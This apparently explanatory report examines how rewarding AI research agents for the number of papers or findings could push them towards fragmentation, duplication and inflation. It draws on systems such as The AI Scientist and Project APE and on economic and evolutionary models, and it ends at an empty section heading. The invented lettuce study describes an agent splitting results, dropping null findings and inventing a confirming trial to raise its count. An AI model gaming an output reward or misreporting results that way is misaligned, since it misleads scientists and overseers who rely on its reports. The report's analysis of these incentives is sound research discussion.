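# How rewards for the number of outputs might shape AI research agents

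## What AI research agents produce and how their output is counted

An AI research agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses tools in a loop to carry out steps of research, such as choosing a question, searching the literature, running experiments and writing up the results. Since 2024, such agents have been able to produce complete scientific papers at very low cost. The people who build, buy and compare agents often judge them by an output count, which is the number of papers, findings, solved problems or completed tasks. Human scientists have worked under similar counts for decades, and critics say the counts led them to split, repeat and overstate their results. Researchers disagree about how much the counts caused this and whether agents will do the same.

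### From a question to a paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and itself chooses the next action within that stage, so not every chatbot used in research qualifies. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides research into eight stages, from generating ideas through experiments, writing and peer review to making posters and slides. Many agents handle a single stage. This report focuses mainly on agents that go from idea to manuscript, because manuscripts are the output people count most readily.

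The best-documented example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the system. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version and a test of it under human peer review. The test took place at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The workshop collected deep-learning ideas that should have worked but did not.

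The run began with a prompt that gave the workshop's broad theme. The system used it to write 25 proposals in core machine learning, each about the length of an abstract, and searched a database of published papers for earlier work on the same ideas. One proposal concerned neural networks' ability to combine familiar parts into new wholes. It suggested adding a penalty during training whenever the network's representation of one item in a sequence differed sharply from that of the previous item.

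A language model then wrote and ran the code for the experiments. If the code crashed, the system recorded the error and could try to fix it. If it worked, a second model that can read images checked the plots. The system kept the variants as branches of a tree and extended the promising ones through four stages: a first working version, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. After each stage, a language model picked the best branch to continue from. The system then wrote the paper in the workshop's format, looked up citations, and revised the text and figures over several passes. An automated reviewer, a language model that takes the place of a human referee, can then score the paper and issue a verdict. Generating a paper this way takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

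The paper reported that the penalty did not improve the network. The team's main role was to choose which ideas, experiments and manuscripts to take further, and they did not edit the text. They submitted three of the 43 papers that the workshop reviewed. Reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI but not which ones. The paper on the training penalty scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two papers did not reach that threshold. The workshop was less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. Yamada and colleagues also inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training data, which makes the results less reliable,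 but if accepted, the paper would still have added one to a count of accepted papers.

The 2024 version of the AI Scientist produced papers for about $15 each, most of it spent on calls to the language model. An independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), obtained seven manuscripts for $6 each, though each also took about 3.5 hours of human work, mainly by an undergraduate. Costs reported in 2026 varied more widely. *NanoResearch* (2026) reports that the successor system, AI Scientist-v2, cost $6.04 per topic, including computing time. Its own system cost $1.43 by the third round, when it could reuse skills and memories from earlier rounds. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose coding agents brief guidelines and got 117 papers for about $1,000, or roughly $9 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*,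 report that the company Analemma's Fully Automated Research System wrote 166 papers in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 each, with access to a cluster of 160 graphics processors.

These figures are not directly comparable, because some include computing time and most leave out human time. Still, even $1,120 is far below a researcher's wages for the months that a paper usually takes. Running such agents also does not require a laboratory's budget. The experiment in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) ran on ordinary paid subscriptions and produced research faster than its authors could review it.

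### Who counts, and what

Developers count papers first of all. The headline figure for FARS is its 166 papers, and Kong and colleagues introduce the same system by an earlier count of 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. Others count solved problems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built mainly at Google improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems taken from papers at leading machine-learning conferences. It also counts papers accepted by automated reviewers. One reviewer accepted 91.9% of the system's papers and another accepted 72.1%, but the system had used the first reviewer's comments to revise its drafts. For *Kosmos* (2025), a system from the company Edison Scientific that analyses datasets, the developers count findings. Scientists who worked with it reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the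 number of cycles it ran, up to the 20 cycles tested.

Benchmark builders, who write standard sets of tasks for comparing systems, usually count completed tasks or average the task scores. Zhang and colleagues list several such sets, among them MLE-bench, with 75 data-science competitions, and PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 conference papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, attach conditions to their count. A scientist proposes an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers, and the agent's submission counts as valid only if it is honest and complete and meets the standard that scientist set. This brings the count closer to quality but takes a lot of work. Ten scientists had to help write the conditions for 15 problems, and they made 112 edits to the drafts.

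Customers count outputs less formally. A company or laboratory that pays for an agent by the month or by the run can compare the bill with the number of usable results. Universities count outputs indirectly when they consider a candidate's publication list in hiring and promotion. A paper that an agent wrote then counts under the name of the agent's owner, and Yamada and colleagues list inflated research credentials among the dangers of systems like theirs.

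The same work can yield very different counts. The AI Scientist went through 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups to produce three workshop submissions, which someone could report as 37 papers or as one success. The count also depends on how much each paper covers. The FARS team aimed for focused contributions, each testing a single hypothesis, rather than full conference papers. A team aiming for larger papers would have reported fewer from the same experiments.

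### Fragmentation, duplication and inflation

Three practices can raise the number of outputs without adding to knowledge, and an invented study illustrates all of them. Suppose an agent is given one greenhouse's records and asked whether cooler nights make lettuce grow faster. The records cover three varieties. One grew 4% faster with cooler nights, and the other two showed no difference. An honest account of these results fits in one paper.

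Fragmentation, also known as salami slicing, means reporting one body of work as several smaller outputs. Here the agent writes a separate paper on each variety, which raises the count from one to three. Every sentence in the papers may be true, but someone who reads only one of them misses the comparison that made the study informative.

Duplication means producing an output that repeats the agent's own earlier work, another agent's work or the existing literature. The agent might analyse the same records a month later and publish the results under new titles, which raises the count from three to six. Duplication can also be unintentional. A second copy of the agent might receive the same records and report the same result, or both copies might miss a 2011 paper that had already answered the question.

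Inflation means claiming more than the work supports. The agent could leave out the two varieties that showed no effect and claim that cool nights make lettuce grow faster. It could go further and invent a confirming trial in a second greenhouse. Neither step increases the number of manuscripts, but inflation raises counts of work that has to pass a filter, such as accepted papers or valuable findings, because it helps weak work pass.

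None of the three can be identified by form alone. Separate papers are reasonable when they answer separate questions, and a repetition presented as a replication is useful science. The objection in each case is that the count has gone up but a well-informed reader has learned nothing new, and establishing that takes judgement.

### Why counts go wrong

Two observations from the 1970s describe what tends to happen to a measure when people use it for control or decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. He was referring to the relationships between money and interest rates that central banks hoped to use to guide policy. In a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's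 law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

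The laws overlap, but Campbell's is the larger claim. If scientists respond to paper counts by splitting their work, the number of papers becomes a poorer guide to what each of them has contributed, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Campbell's further claim, that the science itself gets worse, needs separate evidence.

A count is easier to raise than quality because whoever produces the outputs controls how many there are. Quality depends partly on whether the experiments work, and even a well-designed experiment may fail. It also depends partly on readers, who need time and expertise to recognise it. The FARS system finished its 166 papers in a little over 17 days, and the count was available at once. To assess their quality, Tang and colleagues selected 88 volunteer reviewers, 55 of whom submitted reviews. After a further three weeks of reviewing, 26 papers still had no review. Missing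 materials make checking harder still. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

Ranking systems by papers per dollar also rewards quantity, regardless of quality. The 166 FARS papers cost $186,000. At the $9 per paper that Zhang and colleagues paid, the same money would buy more than 20,000.

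Counting outputs could affect what an agent produces in four ways. Developers may include the count in the training reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's behaviour towards whatever earned a higher score, so a score that rises with the number of outputs favours producing more of them. Selection among systems can have a similar effect even if nobody trained for volume, because developers and buyers who compare counts will keep the systems with the larger ones. Instructions can act more directly, by setting a quota or only a tone. For example, the prompt in the template-based version of The AI Scientist described the model as "an ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". Finally, an owner who gains from a long publication list can launch more runs, divide up the results and submit everything, without changing the agent.

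People hold three views about where this will lead. Some expect counting to distort agents' research as it distorted people's, but faster, because agents cost less and work in greater numbers. Others welcome a large output, including weak papers, provided someone or something can pick out the best of it. A third group blames the people and institutions that do the counting, and says they have to change.

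## The view that counting will distort agents' research as it did people's, only faster

People who expect counting to distort agents' research argue that once a plausible paper takes almost no effort to produce, anyone whose career or sales depend on the number of papers has a reason to produce more of them and less reason to improve each one. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that incentives then move towards quantity and the gaming of metrics, though they call their account of the risks intentionally exaggerated. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research that people largely hand over to AI, gives a more everyday version of the argument. The labour of research kept many dull papers out of the literature because a boring idea was never worth six months of work. That barrier weakens if the same idea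 takes a weekend. Its main concern is correct papers that nobody needed, since reviewers can easily reject obviously bad ones.

Neither work tests the claim. Its strongest support comes from formal models, which show what has to be true for counting to do harm. The older models describe human workers and laboratories, so part of the dispute is about how far they apply to AI.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

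Holmstrom and Milgrom made the economic argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), before the worry about AI. They considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their examples include factory workers on piece rates, who may raise volume at the expense of quality, and teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the tests cover.

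In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. How hard the worker finds the job depends only on the total effort, and the worker is content to do a certain amount for a fixed wage. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the effort as the employer asks. If the employer adds any bonus for each unit of measured output, only effort on the measured task earns extra money, so the worker moves all of it there. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is therefore zero, even when the measure is accurate.

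This result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. In the general version, the best bonus rises and falls with B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes for the worker as effort on the other increases, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly below zero. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

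An AI research agent does not get tired, but its computing budget is limited, so writing a new paper competes with checking the last one. The two tasks may also help each other, for example when code written for one paper makes another easier to test. The fixed-wage remedy is harder to apply to AI agents because it relies on a worker who will do some careful work without a bonus, and whether an AI model will do so depends on how its developers trained it.

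### How poor methods spread without anyone cheating

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker responds to the bonus. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) showed that careless methods can spread among honest scientists without anyone responding to incentives, if the laboratories that publish most are also the ones whose methods others copy.

As evidence that counting had distorted people's research, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. For small effects it averaged 24%, with no upward trend, although methodologists had been asking for larger studies since 1962. Smaldino and McElreath called this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and built a model to check that their explanation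 could work.

The model has 100 laboratories, each with two main traits. Its power, W, is the chance that its whole way of working identifies a true hypothesis as true. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for rigour. More effort means fewer false positives, which are false hypotheses that the laboratory declares true. One formula links the three quantities:

false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

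Effort also takes time. In each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), so the most careless laboratory starts one every step and more careful ones start them less often. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The values in the table were calculated from the model's formulas for that starting point and two lower levels of effort, leaving out replication.

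| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per 100 steps | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62 | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one, partly because it works faster but mostly because it finds effects that don't exist.

Selection then works on these differences. At each step, the model draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the highest payoff, which comes mainly from publications, founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's traits, with occasional small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort fixed and let power change, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 100%, so every study gave a positive result. They considered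 this unrealistic because no research group could get away with it. When they held power at 0.8 and let effort change, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied.

They then added replication, on terms that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. A simpler simulation without inheritance showed why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores of all, so a system that copies its top performers would copy the careless ones.

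Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the main result, but also found a coding error. In the original program, a laboratory's inherited tendency to replicate had no effect on its behavior or success, so the tendency drifted up to about 8%. In the corrected version, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies before falling again. A replication always earned a payoff of 0.5. A new study earned about 0.125 on average at high effort, because most gave no positive result, but 0.68 at the lowest effort. Laboratories therefore did well by turning out careless replications until their effort had fallen far enough for careless new studies to earn more.

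Smaldino and McElreath thought their conclusion would still hold if negative results were harder to publish or if less effort meant more output, but they did not test every combination of their model's settings. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, reran a later version with half of all hypotheses true instead of a tenth. Fewer of the published findings were false, but the pattern was similar. Smaldino and McElreath also noted that publication counts rarely decide a scientist's career alone, and that importance, quality and the respect of colleagues may outweigh them in some fields.

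The "only faster" part of the view rests on how agents are copied. Selection needs variation that affects success and can be inherited. Students inherit their supervisors' habits imperfectly and over years, whereas a developer can copy an agent's code and prompts exactly, run a hundred variants overnight and keep the one with the most accepted papers. The original simulations ran for a million steps, or roughly 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, which is far longer than science has existed. That number depends on how often and how far the researchers let traits change, so it isn't a forecast, and they expected deliberate imitation of successful colleagues to speed things up. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of change than for its speed, but short generations would remove one reason for thinking the process too slow to matter.

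### When careful work also publishes more

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort never helps a laboratory to publish. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this. They let effort improve the choice of hypotheses as well, since a laboratory that reads widely and develops theory will waste fewer studies on ideas that were never likely to be true. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes

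(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

where b₀ is the chance at minimum effort and b₁ is the most that effort can achieve. With b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%, a laboratory with an effort of 10 picks true hypotheses about 23% of the time.

They compared three worlds, each with 100 laboratories and no replication. Effort collapsed, as before, when every hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true, and it still collapsed when every hypothesis had a 25% chance. In the third world, laboratories could raise the chance from 1% towards 25% by working harder. Effort rose, and false positives fell close to the lowest rate that the methods allowed. In that world, a careful laboratory that cuts its effort a little picks worse hypotheses but still tests them fairly strictly, so it gets fewer positive results and publishes less.

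This is a serious reply because it shows that pressure to publish need not ruin research, but it depends on certain conditions. A field needs methods that can achieve a low false-positive rate and enough theory to tell strong hypotheses from weak ones. Replication can make up for some weakness in either, but it is not enough alone. The bad outcome also remains stable, whatever the field does, as long as a new finding is rewarded more than a replication. Stewart and Plotkin include this in their four rules for promoting good science, warning that low-effort publication of any and all hypotheses is always a danger.

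The good outcome is also less secure than it looks. With the values in that simulation, at most 28% of a careful laboratory's studies can give a positive result, made up of the 25% that test true hypotheses and 4% of the rest. A laboratory that dropped straight to minimum effort would declare every hypothesis true and publish more than three times as much. Laboratories in the simulation don't do this because their effort changes by only one unit at a time, and a small cut lowers output. The developer of an AI agent can make a much larger change, such as deleting a whole checking stage. Journals might notice an agent that confirmed everything, but then their checks, rather than the reward for choosing good hypotheses, would be protecting the research.

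Much therefore depends on which parts of research AI speeds up. If it speeds up experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running, time spent on careful thought means more lost output than it used to, and the good outcome becomes harder to sustain. If it also speeds up literature searches and theory, Stewart and Plotkin's result may hold for agents too.

### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

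The laboratory models treat journals as fixed, but more recent work lets checking change as the number of papers grows. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines verification pressure as the number of claims arriving, multiplied by the effort a decisive check takes and divided by the capacity for checking. If the pressure is 2, reviewers can properly check half the claims and must judge the rest on appearances.

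An author in this model divides effort between getting the science right and polishing the paper's appearance. Polish raises the score only when nobody checks the paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first unit of effort on the science adds 0.6 to a paper's expected score, later units add less, and each unit of polish adds 1 if the paper goes unchecked. At a venue that checks 40% of papers or fewer, polish adds at least 0.6 on average, so an author who cares only about the score puts no effort into the science. The venue may still look healthy at that point. If errors in superficial judgements vary as much as the papers' true value, the formula of You and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.86 between scores and true value when reviewers check 40% of papers.

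*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the choices of reviewers as well as authors. Authors do either acceptance-oriented work, planned around what reviewers reward, or exploratory work, which is less certain to be recognized. Reviewers either check carefully or judge by signals that are quick to assess, such as presentation and familiar experimental structure. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

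An author's payoff from a submission is Bp − c, where B is the private benefit of acceptance, p is the chance of acceptance and c is the cost of producing the work. Let y be the share of reviews that are cheap. The extra payoff from acceptance-oriented work, compared with exploratory work, is

α + βy

The constant α is the extra payoff when all reviewing is careful. It consists of the saving in production cost plus B times the difference in acceptance chances. The slope β measures how much better acceptance-oriented work does as cheap reviewing spreads. Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work. The extra payoff to a reviewer from cheap checking is

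γ + κx

Here γ is the value of the time that cheap checking saves at the ordinary workload, minus the reviewer's private reward for accuracy and any other cost of careless reviewing. The slope κ reflects the extra workload that acceptance-oriented authors create. Practices that pay better spread, according to two equations:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

dy/dt = ρy(1 − y)(γ + κx)

where ρ sets how quickly reviewers adapt compared with authors.

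Suppose that β and κ are positive, that α and γ are negative, and that α + β and γ + κ are positive. When more of one side takes its shortcut, the other side's shortcut becomes more attractive. The community ends up in one of two stable states: either all authors explore and all reviewers check carefully, or all authors aim at acceptance and all reviewers check with little effort. In either state, a single author or reviewer who switches alone does worse.

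Liu and colleagues illustrate this with numbers they chose rather than estimated from a real conference. Acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff, while acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1 and exploratory work subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and low-effort reviewers have these rates swapped. This gives α = −0.1 and β = 0.4, so authors do better with acceptance-oriented work once more than 25% of reviews are low-effort. With γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, reviewers do better with low-effort checking once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

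When only one of these thresholds has been passed, the same rules can produce either result, depending on which side of a boundary the community starts. The boundary runs through the point where both thresholds are exactly met. If authors and reviewers adapt at the same speed, a community in which 20% of authors aim at acceptance recovers as long as fewer than about 58% of reviews are low-effort. If 80% of authors aim at acceptance, it recovers only if fewer than about 5% of reviews are low-effort. Of 1,681 starting points tested at equal speeds, 532 led to careful science.

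Liu and colleagues assign a scientific value of 1 to an accepted exploratory paper and 0.6 to an accepted acceptance-oriented one. The same number of papers is accepted in both states, so the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. This loss results from the values they chose. When they instead set the value of acceptance-oriented papers at 1.2, everyone in the model behaved as before, but scientific value rose.

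AI could push this model towards the bad state if it reduced the effort of acceptance-oriented work more than that of exploration, or let authors produce more acceptance-oriented work. If it instead made both kinds of work effortless, acceptance-oriented work would no longer have the advantage of taking less effort, α would fall to −0.2, and authors would stay with exploration until half of all reviews were low-effort. Liu and colleagues tested higher output by doubling what acceptance-oriented authors produced. Acceptance-oriented work then rewarded authors more even when every review was careful, and the good state was no longer stable. Yet on their original values, the bad state would now yield 0.78 units of accepted value per author, more than the 0.65 of the careful state, because twice as many weaker papers add up to more. Whether this is an improvement depends on the effort of reading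 them all, which the total leaves out.

### Why cheap writing makes splitting pay

None of these models covers splitting directly, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent has finished a study, and its owner can submit it as one full paper or as four slices. Each acceptance is worth 10 to the owner, whatever the paper's size, much as some national funding rules have rewarded universities for each publication. Each write-up costs c. The full paper has a 0.4 chance of acceptance, and each slice has a 0.25 chance.

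The full paper yields 10 × 0.4 − c, or 4 − c, on average. The four slices yield 4 × (10 × 0.25 − c), or 10 − 4c. If each write-up subtracts 2 from the return, both plans yield 2 and the owner has no reason to prefer either. If each subtracts only 0.1, the full paper yields 3.9 and the slices yield 9.6. Splitting now yields more only because c has fallen, since the reward, the reviewers' standards and the owner's honesty are all unchanged.

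The result depends on the acceptance rates. If each slice had only a 0.1 chance, four of them would bring in 4 on average, the same as the full paper, and splitting would be worse than submitting the full paper at any positive writing cost. Splitting would also lose its advantage if the count gave each slice less credit, for instance 4 points instead of 10. A submission fee of 2 would have the same effect, by replacing the cost that writing used to impose. In *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021) similarly use models of journal submission to show that several mechanisms can keep authors honest about the quality of their work. Low writing costs therefore remove one barrier to splitting, and preventing it then depends on the others.

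Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, reached a similar result for the size of studies. Using values from the scientific literature, they calculated that researchers who want to maximise their career success would do best to spend most of their effort looking for new results in small studies with a statistical power of only 10% to 40%. About half of these researchers' published studies would reach wrong conclusions. Dividing a fixed budget among many small experiments does more damage than dividing one sound experiment among several papers, because the small experiments are unreliable.

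Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how a whole field changes when papers take less effort to write. An author writes (b₀ + bu)/c papers. Here b₀ is the benefit the author gets from a paper merely existing, for example in a count used for hiring, b is the further benefit if readers use it, u is the chance that they do, and c is again the effort of writing. If c falls to a twentieth, an author whom nobody reads writes 20 times as many papers. Without b₀, that author would write none, so in this model people write unread papers only because papers are counted. Readers' attention does not grow, so the share of papers they verify shrinks towards zero. The trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

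Two simulations suggest how the pressure could spread to researchers who do not want to publish more. In *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), 10% of academics use AI to raise their output from 2 papers a year to 20, and journals keep the number they send to reviewers roughly constant by rejecting more at the first look. The academics who still write 2 papers a year see their median number of accepted papers fall from 5 to 3, while the AI users reach 35. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a research community in which language models play the researchers, reviewers and funders. Doubling the number of papers that each project could submit raised accepted output by 63% to 69% in worlds made up of universities. When the supply of grants stayed fixed, it also cut the share of the original researchers still active after ten years from 39% to 24%. The simulated researchers submitted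 existing papers instead of writing their own, so the experiment could not show whether they would have split or weakened their work.

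## The view that more output is good if the best of it can be picked out

Many weak papers do little harm if readers can find the good ones and ignore the rest. People who favor more output therefore judge research by its best results rather than its average. They would prefer 20 papers with one important finding among them to two competent papers with none.

### More attempts, more successes

For human scientists, the argument rests on the equal-odds rule, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton set out in *Creative Productivity* (1997). The rule holds that a scientist's number of successful works, or hits, rises in proportion to the total number of works:

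H = ρT + u

Here T is the total number of works, H is the number of hits, ρ is the average share of works that succeed, and u is random variation. If ρ is 5%, a scientist who writes 40 papers can expect two hits, and one who writes 200 can expect ten. Prolific scientists also have more failures, but their average paper is no worse than anyone else's.

Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar (2016), in *Quantity and/or Quality?*, looked for this pattern among about 48,000 researchers in Sweden. They compared how many papers each researcher published from 2008 to 2011 with how many of those papers had become highly cited by 2014. They found that the more productive researchers had more highly cited papers, and concluded that higher productivity was a gain for science rather than a perverse effect of evaluating people by their output.

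However, this evidence compares different people. A talented researcher with a large grant may write more papers and also better ones, so pressing someone else to write more might not produce hits at the same rate. AI agents avoid part of this problem because a developer can run the same agent on more topics without changing how it works. Its hit rate should stay about the same until good topics run short.

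If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N runs all fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. At the $9 per paper that Zhang and colleagues paid, 300 attempts would cost $2,700.

This works only if the attempts are independent, but agents' ideas tend to be similar. If the 300 attempts were ten versions each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would drop from 95% to 26%.

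A computing budget can also be used to improve each attempt instead of making more attempts. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, The AI Scientist's papers scored better with the team's automated reviewer when the system had more computing time for each one. If ten times the computing raises a paper's chance of success from 1% to 10%, ten such papers have a 65% chance of including at least one success, slightly better than 100 papers at 1%. The smaller batch is then the better choice, because it also leaves a tenth as many papers to check.

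### Small findings for machine readers

Another argument for volume is that splitting a study hurts human readers, who have to find the pieces and put them back together, but a computer can do this quickly. Advocates of nanopublications wanted scientists to publish in small pieces long before AI agents wrote papers. Paul Groth, Andrew Gibson and Jan Velterop (2010), in *The Anatomy of a Nanopublication*, describe a format that holds one scientific statement in machine-readable form, along with context such as who made it and where it came from. The invented lettuce study would become three nanopublications, one for each variety, all linked to the same greenhouse records. A program could collect the three and restore the comparison that someone who read only one paper would miss.

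A similar argument applies to negative results. No human researcher can keep up with thousands of failed experiments, but an agent can search a database of them before it starts work. If 20 laboratories would each have spent $50 testing an idea that doesn't work, a public record of the first failure saves the other 19 a total of $950.

Groth, Gibson and Velterop wanted to make statements easier to find and attribute, not to defend paper counts. Their argument applies to AI agents only if the pieces are accurately labeled. A program that counts three papers on one greenhouse as three independent studies will overestimate the evidence, and an owner who gains from a long publication list has little reason to point out the connection. Machine reading makes accurately labeled fragments less of a burden on readers, but it doesn't remove the incentive to disguise fragments as independent studies.

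### A thousand economics papers from Zurich

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich put the case for volume into practice from January to April 2026, when it generated 1,000 papers, each on the effects of a policy. Governments adopt far more taxes, subsidies and laws than economists have time to study. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) write in *Verifying the Verifiers* that trustworthy AI papers would allow "evidence generation at unprecedented scale: cheap, rapid, and global", but that if the papers are full of errors, "production at scale is a bad idea".

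According to a summary of the Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code proposes questions, downloads public data, runs the statistics and writes the papers. If the data for a question are unavailable, the agent is supposed to choose another question rather than invent them. Eleven other models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts and audit the code. The finished papers then enter a tournament against published research. Papers that fail the checks for fabricated data or replication receive extra losses. The team does not yet offer the results for use, and a catalogue entry records the project's disclaimer that nobody should base policy on them.

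In each match of the tournament, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite picks the better of two papers. Its instructions favour new questions, credible methods and openness about limitations, even when a study finds no effect. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) explains that each paper has an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which are updated after every match, and that papers are ranked by μ − 3σ. Subtracting the uncertainty keeps a paper from reaching the top through one or two lucky wins.

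The human papers came from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, and won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers. Li (2026) tried to find out why in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, using 912 of the AI papers and 41 human ones. To judge the ideas alone, Li had a language model reduce each paper's abstract and introduction to a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, without results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that each idea was exceptional. The average was 16.5% for AI papers and 47.1% for human ones. To judge execution, Li had Gemini score the full papers on six aspects, such as data quality and statistical method. AI papers averaged 3.84 out of 5 and human papers 4.38. The two groups did about equally well at checking whether their results held up under different assumptions.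 The AI papers were weakest at explaining why an effect occurred.

Li attributes about 71% of the gap to ideas and 29% to execution. Those shares come from the relative size of the two differences, 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution, so they don't mean that better ideas would close 71% of the gap in matches. Execution scores correlated more strongly with a paper's tournament rank (0.40) than idea scores did (0.22).

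The AI papers also relied heavily on difference-in-differences, which 74% of them used, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI One-Shot Papers* reports a similar concentration in a separate count of 592 APE papers, and warns that the method looks mechanical but takes judgement to use well.

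Only seven of the 912 AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution, which someone who cares about the average would call a failure. A supporter of volume could point out that the bar was high. If the two scores are as weakly related among the human papers as they are overall, about a quarter of the human papers, or ten, would clear it. The AI system came close to that number by making 22 times as many papers. At its success rate, a batch of 90 papers has an even chance of including at least one that clears the bar.

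This reading depends on whether language models picked the right seven. The two models that scored ideas gave the AI papers very different averages, 30.9% and 2.1%, and they were trained mostly on management research rather than economics. Some of the seven probably also scored well by luck, as happens whenever someone picks the top few from a large group using an imperfect measure.

Zampa found another reason for caution in a sample of 928 AI papers. These papers did better in the tournament when their topics were close to a large existing literature, while the human papers showed no clear pattern. Agents may do their best work where there is plenty to imitate, or the judge may prefer familiar topics. Zampa leans towards the first explanation but considers the evidence only suggestive because there were so few human papers. If the first explanation is right, high volume will add most to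 the subjects that economists have already studied most.

Newer results cast more doubt on the papers themselves. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a November report in *The Economist* that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on all 1,000 papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, in some cases one that invalidated the main result. If the seven best papers in Li's study were no sounder than the rest, only about one of them would be free of severe errors. *The Economist* and the checking company Refine also examined 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and found a grave error in one in ten. The two sets of papers were checked differently, so the rates are not directly comparable.

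### How good the filter has to be

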